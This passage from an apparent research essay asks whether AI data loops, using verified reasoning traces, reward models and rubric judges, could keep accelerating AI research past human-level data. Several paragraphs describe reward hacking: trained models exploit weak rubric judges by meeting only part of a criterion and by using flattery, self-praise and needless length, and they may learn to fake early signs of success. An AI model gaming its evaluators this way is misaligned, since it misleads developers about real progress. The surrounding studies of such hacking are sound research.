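So far the elasticities have been constant, but a data loop that depends on problems with reliable verifiers will probably weaken as the model solves them. Suppose the research loop is 0.6 and the data loop starts at 0.5, for a total of 1.1, and the data loop's strength is proportional to the number of those problems the model still can't solve.

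| Unsolved problems remaining | Data loop | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Progress accelerates until the model has solved a fifth of the problems, then continues without the loops speeding it up further. A one-term takeoff model fitted to data from before that point would extrapolate the acceleration indefinitely.

Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and describe two ways it can end when AI improves only one part of the system. First, that part may be close to its limit. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, improving that software can at most double its speed. Second, another part may become the bottleneck. If a process accounts for half the compute in a training run, eliminating that compute would only halve the total. Both could apply to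 traces, since a model can't do better than solving every available problem, and even perfect solutions won't help a network too small to learn them.

New problems and verifiers could start another burst of progress. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to check experimental designs, the number of unsolved but checkable problems would jump, and the data loop would strengthen again. Progress might then come in bursts, with the research loop determining when the next one begins. *Recursive Criticality* describes the same possibility for new research paradigms, each of which opens up opportunities that later run out.

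A short spurt can still have lasting effects. In one of that paper's scenarios, feedback rises slightly above the threshold and then falls below it again. AI reaches the halfway point to its assumed ceiling after 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without feedback. In another scenario, feedback never reaches the threshold, but AI still gets to the halfway point 2.7 years earlier than it would without feedback. Mikhail Burtsev, the paper's author, chose these feedback strengths to show different patterns, not to estimate real ones. Still, the scenarios show how even a weak or temporary data loop could affect a forecast.

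We can't tell from a period of acceleration how long it will last. Ord points out that whether growth explodes depends on what happens to the returns at capability levels nobody has observed yet. For the data loop, it would be more useful to know how many checkable problems remain and how quickly people or models can add more.

### How to measure h and d

Several measurements inside a company would show whether the data loop deserves its own term:

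- **How much better traces get (h).** The company gives two successive models the same problems and the same computing, then compares how many useful traces they write. If a model that is 10% more capable writes 15% more, h is about 1.5. The problems should include some that the older model never solved, since a raw count would treat another easy solution as equal to the first solution of a hard problem.
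- **How much traces help (d).** The company trains copies of one model on different amounts of otherwise similar traces. If doubling the amount makes the model 15% more capable, d is about 0.2.
- **Both together (hd).** In the two-teacher experiment from the previous section, hd is roughly the share of the newer teacher's lead that its students keep. The students have to be about as strong as the teachers. If they are much weaker, the experiment mostly measures how well they catch up.
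- **Transfer to research (m).** The company tests the same students on research tasks as well as on problems like those in the traces.
- **Saturation.** It repeats these measurements over several rounds, and records how many checkable problems the newest model still fails to solve.
- **Generation time.** Ord proposes that leading laboratories report how long their loops take, especially for pre-training and RLVR. The equivalent for the data loop is the time from finishing one teacher to finishing the next.

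Outsiders could roughly check d by looking at a company's spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, its spending on each research input is proportional to that input's elasticity. By the same reasoning, if a company used a tenth as much compute to generate traces as to train on all its data, d would be about a tenth of the elasticity of capability to training compute, or 0.65 on the index's scale.

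A data loop of 0.4 would then require h to be about 0.6, so each extra index point would have to help as much as writing 85% more traces. Over a year in which the index rises 15 points, that compounds to the equivalent of writing about 10,000 times as many traces. Such a large factor isn't impossible, because the first solution to a hard problem may be worth more than any number of solutions to easy ones. But it suggests that a company spending so little on traces either has a weak data loop or would gain by spending more.

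Nobody outside the companies has the figures for this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their spending on data, the inference computing they use for research, and the computing they use for post-training. To help model the data loop, the data figures would need to separate payments to people who write problems and answers from the computing that models use to write traces.

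## Would the loop keep working beyond human-level data?

AI companies pay people to write problems and answers because people still do many things better than AI. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI writer willdepue estimates that spending on outside data suppliers is roughly $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. But companies can't pay experts for demonstrations better than the best expert can produce. Once AI outperformed the experts, it would have to produce further improvements in data quality itself, and a takeoff model fitted to today's progress might be too optimistic.

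Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's September 2026 analysis of data shortages, expects the shortages to delay a software intelligence explosion but not to stop its acceleration. He would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A developer short of quantity needs more examples like the ones it has, such as more programming problems of the same difficulty. One short of quality needs better examples of the same skills, such as harder problems or an expert's step-by-step solutions. One short of coverage has no examples of some skill. For instance, it might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

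He expects the quantity of data to matter least. Software progress also reduces the amount of data needed, so a forecast that extrapolates this progress doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in many experiments. He worries more that some new methods show their advantage only in larger training runs, as the Transformer did over the LSTM. That could block an intelligence explosion, but he counts it as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

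### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson's "human-quality ceiling" is roughly the best data that a company can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built, though he concedes that the term is vague. Below the ceiling, companies improve data mostly by finding or copying skill that already exists. They filter out bad web pages, hire specialists and turn existing software into exercises. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

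Above the ceiling, AI has no better human work to copy, so it would have to write better demonstrations than any in its training data, for example by using far more computing power on each one. It would also have to design exercises that teach a model to write better software than any that exists. Davidson thinks AI could do both, but expects progress to slow when AI passes the ceiling because both are harder than copying people.

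Training data can still improve beyond human level, because an expert can write a problem that no person can solve, along with a test for whether a solution is correct. If a model passes the test, its reasoning trace is above human level, as AlphaGo Zero's games were in Go.

Davidson adds that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. By Epoch AI's measures, progress in mathematics and programming sped up when reasoning models arrived, which fits that view. But companies spent much more on data and reinforcement learning over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown. Mathematics and programming may also be a poor guide to other fields because they have reliable tests.

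### New methods without a literature

Language models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs. If AI invents a replacement, models will have no such literature to learn from, because research will have moved beyond what people have written about. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax".

People can master a new idea from a few papers, but today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Davidson therefore thinks AI might match human researchers on methods people invented but fall behind them on methods it invented itself. Training the next model on AI's own paper about a new method would help only a little. AI would also have to write the tutorials and programs that don't yet exist for the method, and practise using it in many settings. In the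 two-loop model from the previous section, a successful invention would make some of the stored traces out of date, and the data loop would have to replace them.

Davidson expects this drawback to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do. AI might even become better than people at adopting new methods, because thousands of copies could practise a technique as soon as one of them invented it.

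A commenter on the essay suspects acceleration may not be possible before AI reaches that efficiency. Good researchers must keep updating their sense of which experiments are promising, usually from few examples. If AI can't do this, it may never invent the more efficient learning method that Davidson relies on. Davidson thinks AI could compensate with greater speed, more copies and constant checking.

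### Would a handicap stop the acceleration?

Davidson argues that both obstacles slow each step beyond human-level data by about the same factor, so the slowdown doesn't grow from one step to the next. Every step there has to proceed without unused human expertise to draw on, and each new method has no existing literature.

Suppose successive improvements of equal size would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each a third less than the one before. If a shortage of data makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, which still shrink by a third each time. The table continues the series and adds cases where the percentage changes from step to step.

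| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Steps take 1.5, 2.25, 3.4… times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3, 6… times as long | 18 | 24 | 32 | 43 | 57 |
| Every step takes 3 months longer | 15 | 11 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

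Let q be the length of each step relative to the one before, without any handicap, and let g be the factor by which the handicap grows from one step to the next. The steps keep shrinking if

g × q < 1

In the example, q is two thirds, so acceleration continues as long as the handicap grows by less than 50% at each step. This margin is wide only because the example assumes strong acceleration. With the median values in Forethought's simulation, each doubling of software takes just 3.4% less time than the last. A constant handicap would not cancel that acceleration, however large it was, but one that grew by 3.5% per doubling would.

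In the last row of the table, every step includes a fixed wait. The steps keep getting shorter but can never take less than three months, so the acceleration gradually fades.

Davidson also considers a more favourable possibility, in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. Suppose this has made each step 20% harder than the last, so that each has taken a fifth less time than the one before, instead of a third less. Once AI passes the ceiling, the extra difficulty stops growing and each step takes a third less time than the last, so progress accelerates more strongly than the past trend would suggest. He leans towards a sudden slowdown instead, because creating better data from scratch is so different from copying existing data.

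The handicap stays constant only if AI gets better at judging work as quickly as it gets better at producing it. Where there is no exact test, the developer has to hope that skills learned in mathematics and programming carry over, or find another way to score the work.

### Do skills learned with exact tests carry over?

Results from 2025 were mostly discouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other fields. When the researchers trained a small model themselves, training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped in areas such as law, finance and medicine.

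The effect also depends on how a model is trained. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned to imitate traces in which a stronger model had reached the right answer, and another was trained with RLVR on the same problems. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and on four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation.

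| Training | Mathematics | Tests with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Imitating accepted traces | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| RLVR | 53.8 | 53.2 |

So traces with correct answers can still damage a student model's other skills. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in other material, as DeepSeek did for R1. But developers running a data loop would miss the problem if they measured only mathematics scores.

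Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models to act in one of five simulated settings, such as an online shop or a household. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the setting used for training, but the average change in the other four ranged from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. Within a setting, practice carried over well to harder tasks. Training on easy shopping tasks alone raised one model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training in several settings gave better overall results. In Davidson's terms, a model can use what it knows to work on better examples of a skill it already practises, but it may need new exercises to extend its coverage.

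More recent work with larger models is more encouraging. The data supplier Surge AI trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, so it may have learned a general habit of checking its work.

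But the gain on office tasks held out of training was three times as large, at 17.5 points. The researchers ran the full experiment only once. They also began by training the model on 3,000 traces from the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may be ordinary distillation. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of tool use after reinforcement learning on about 2,000 artificial tasks with exact checks. Scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose modestly.

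One explanation for the mixed results is that skills transfer more easily between subjects that pre-training covered well. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason for strong transfer between mathematics, code and science. If this explanation is right, transfer would be weakest for methods that AI has just invented. AI would then need to create more practice material for each new method, which would add to Davidson's paradigm tax.

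### Can model judges replace exact tests?

A developer can also score open-ended work with a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with exact verification by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, tests answers to open-ended requests.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
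|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with an exact verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics, although its reward model had no correct answers to compare with. Training with the exact verifier helped much less with open-ended requests. Another group's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, did no better on those requests. These results suggest that a loop doesn't always need exact tests. But the reward model was trained on human preferences, so it may not recognise work that goes beyond what people can judge.

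In 2025 several groups published methods that use rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a research proposal gives 3 points for including a control, 2 for estimating the compute needed and 1 for stating what result would count against the idea. A proposal that meets only the first two criteria scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83, even if the experiment isn't worth running.

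*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, another supplier of training data, tested such rewards in medicine and science. With a weak judge, training produced large gains that stronger judges did not confirm. For example, the model learned to meet only part of a multi-part criterion. This exploitation grew during training. A stronger judge reduced it considerably but didn't eliminate it. Even when rubric scores improved, judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training, because the rubric had left out important faults.

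*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes varying the scoring rubric during training so that a model can't earn a high score by following a template. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a judge known biases to study when a model starts exploiting them. Flattery, self-praise and needless length are among the tricks that raise judges' scores.

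These experiments support the idea of a growing handicap when the judge stays fixed. The longer a model trains against the same judge, the less a rising score shows real improvement, so a developer would need better judges as its models improved. J-Zero's Judge, which learned alongside the model, kept a small loop going for longer, but nobody has published a comparable test with frontier models.

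### Skills nobody has recorded and results that take months

Other sceptics doubt that companies can get the data they need to automate research. The publication Transformer points out that AI research includes skills that people learn mainly from experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running a computing cluster the size of a small city. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks a developer would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to years. Some data doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows how to run a company successfully through decades of unpredictable change.

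Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training exercises for leading AI developers. He told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people skilled at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. He warned that a supplier that tries to work too fast will just produce "slop".

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that learning more efficiently won't help where there is nothing to learn from. People have written plenty about most jobs but have rarely recorded the steps of doing them. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Simulated practice requires a way to recognize success, which AI may lack in a field it has yet to understand. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software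 problems.

His essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, so much of it doesn't apply to AI research alone. Davidson points out that an AI company does AI research itself, so it can see where its models fail, ask its own experts for help and build exercises that target those failures. For other jobs, he expects AI to develop a better way of learning and then apply it to real data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from. Reed doubts that AI could identify the best way of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

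Long delays before a result arrives are harder to overcome. If it takes six months to find out whether a research programme worked, a developer can't use the outcome to train a successor any sooner. Running many programmes at once produces more results but doesn't make the first one arrive earlier. The developer could reward early signs of success instead, but this might train AI to produce those signs whether or not the research succeeds. Unless AI learns to predict the outcomes reliably, the wait is like the fixed delay in the table and takes up a larger share of each cycle as everything else speeds up.

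The evidence mostly supports Davidson's constant handicap for work with quick and exact tests, such as making a program run faster, but it suggests a growing handicap, or at least a fixed delay, for choosing research directions. Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because developers have many examples of code but far fewer of good research judgement. His case for continued acceleration is therefore strongest if AI has acquired that judgement by the time it passes the human-quality ceiling.
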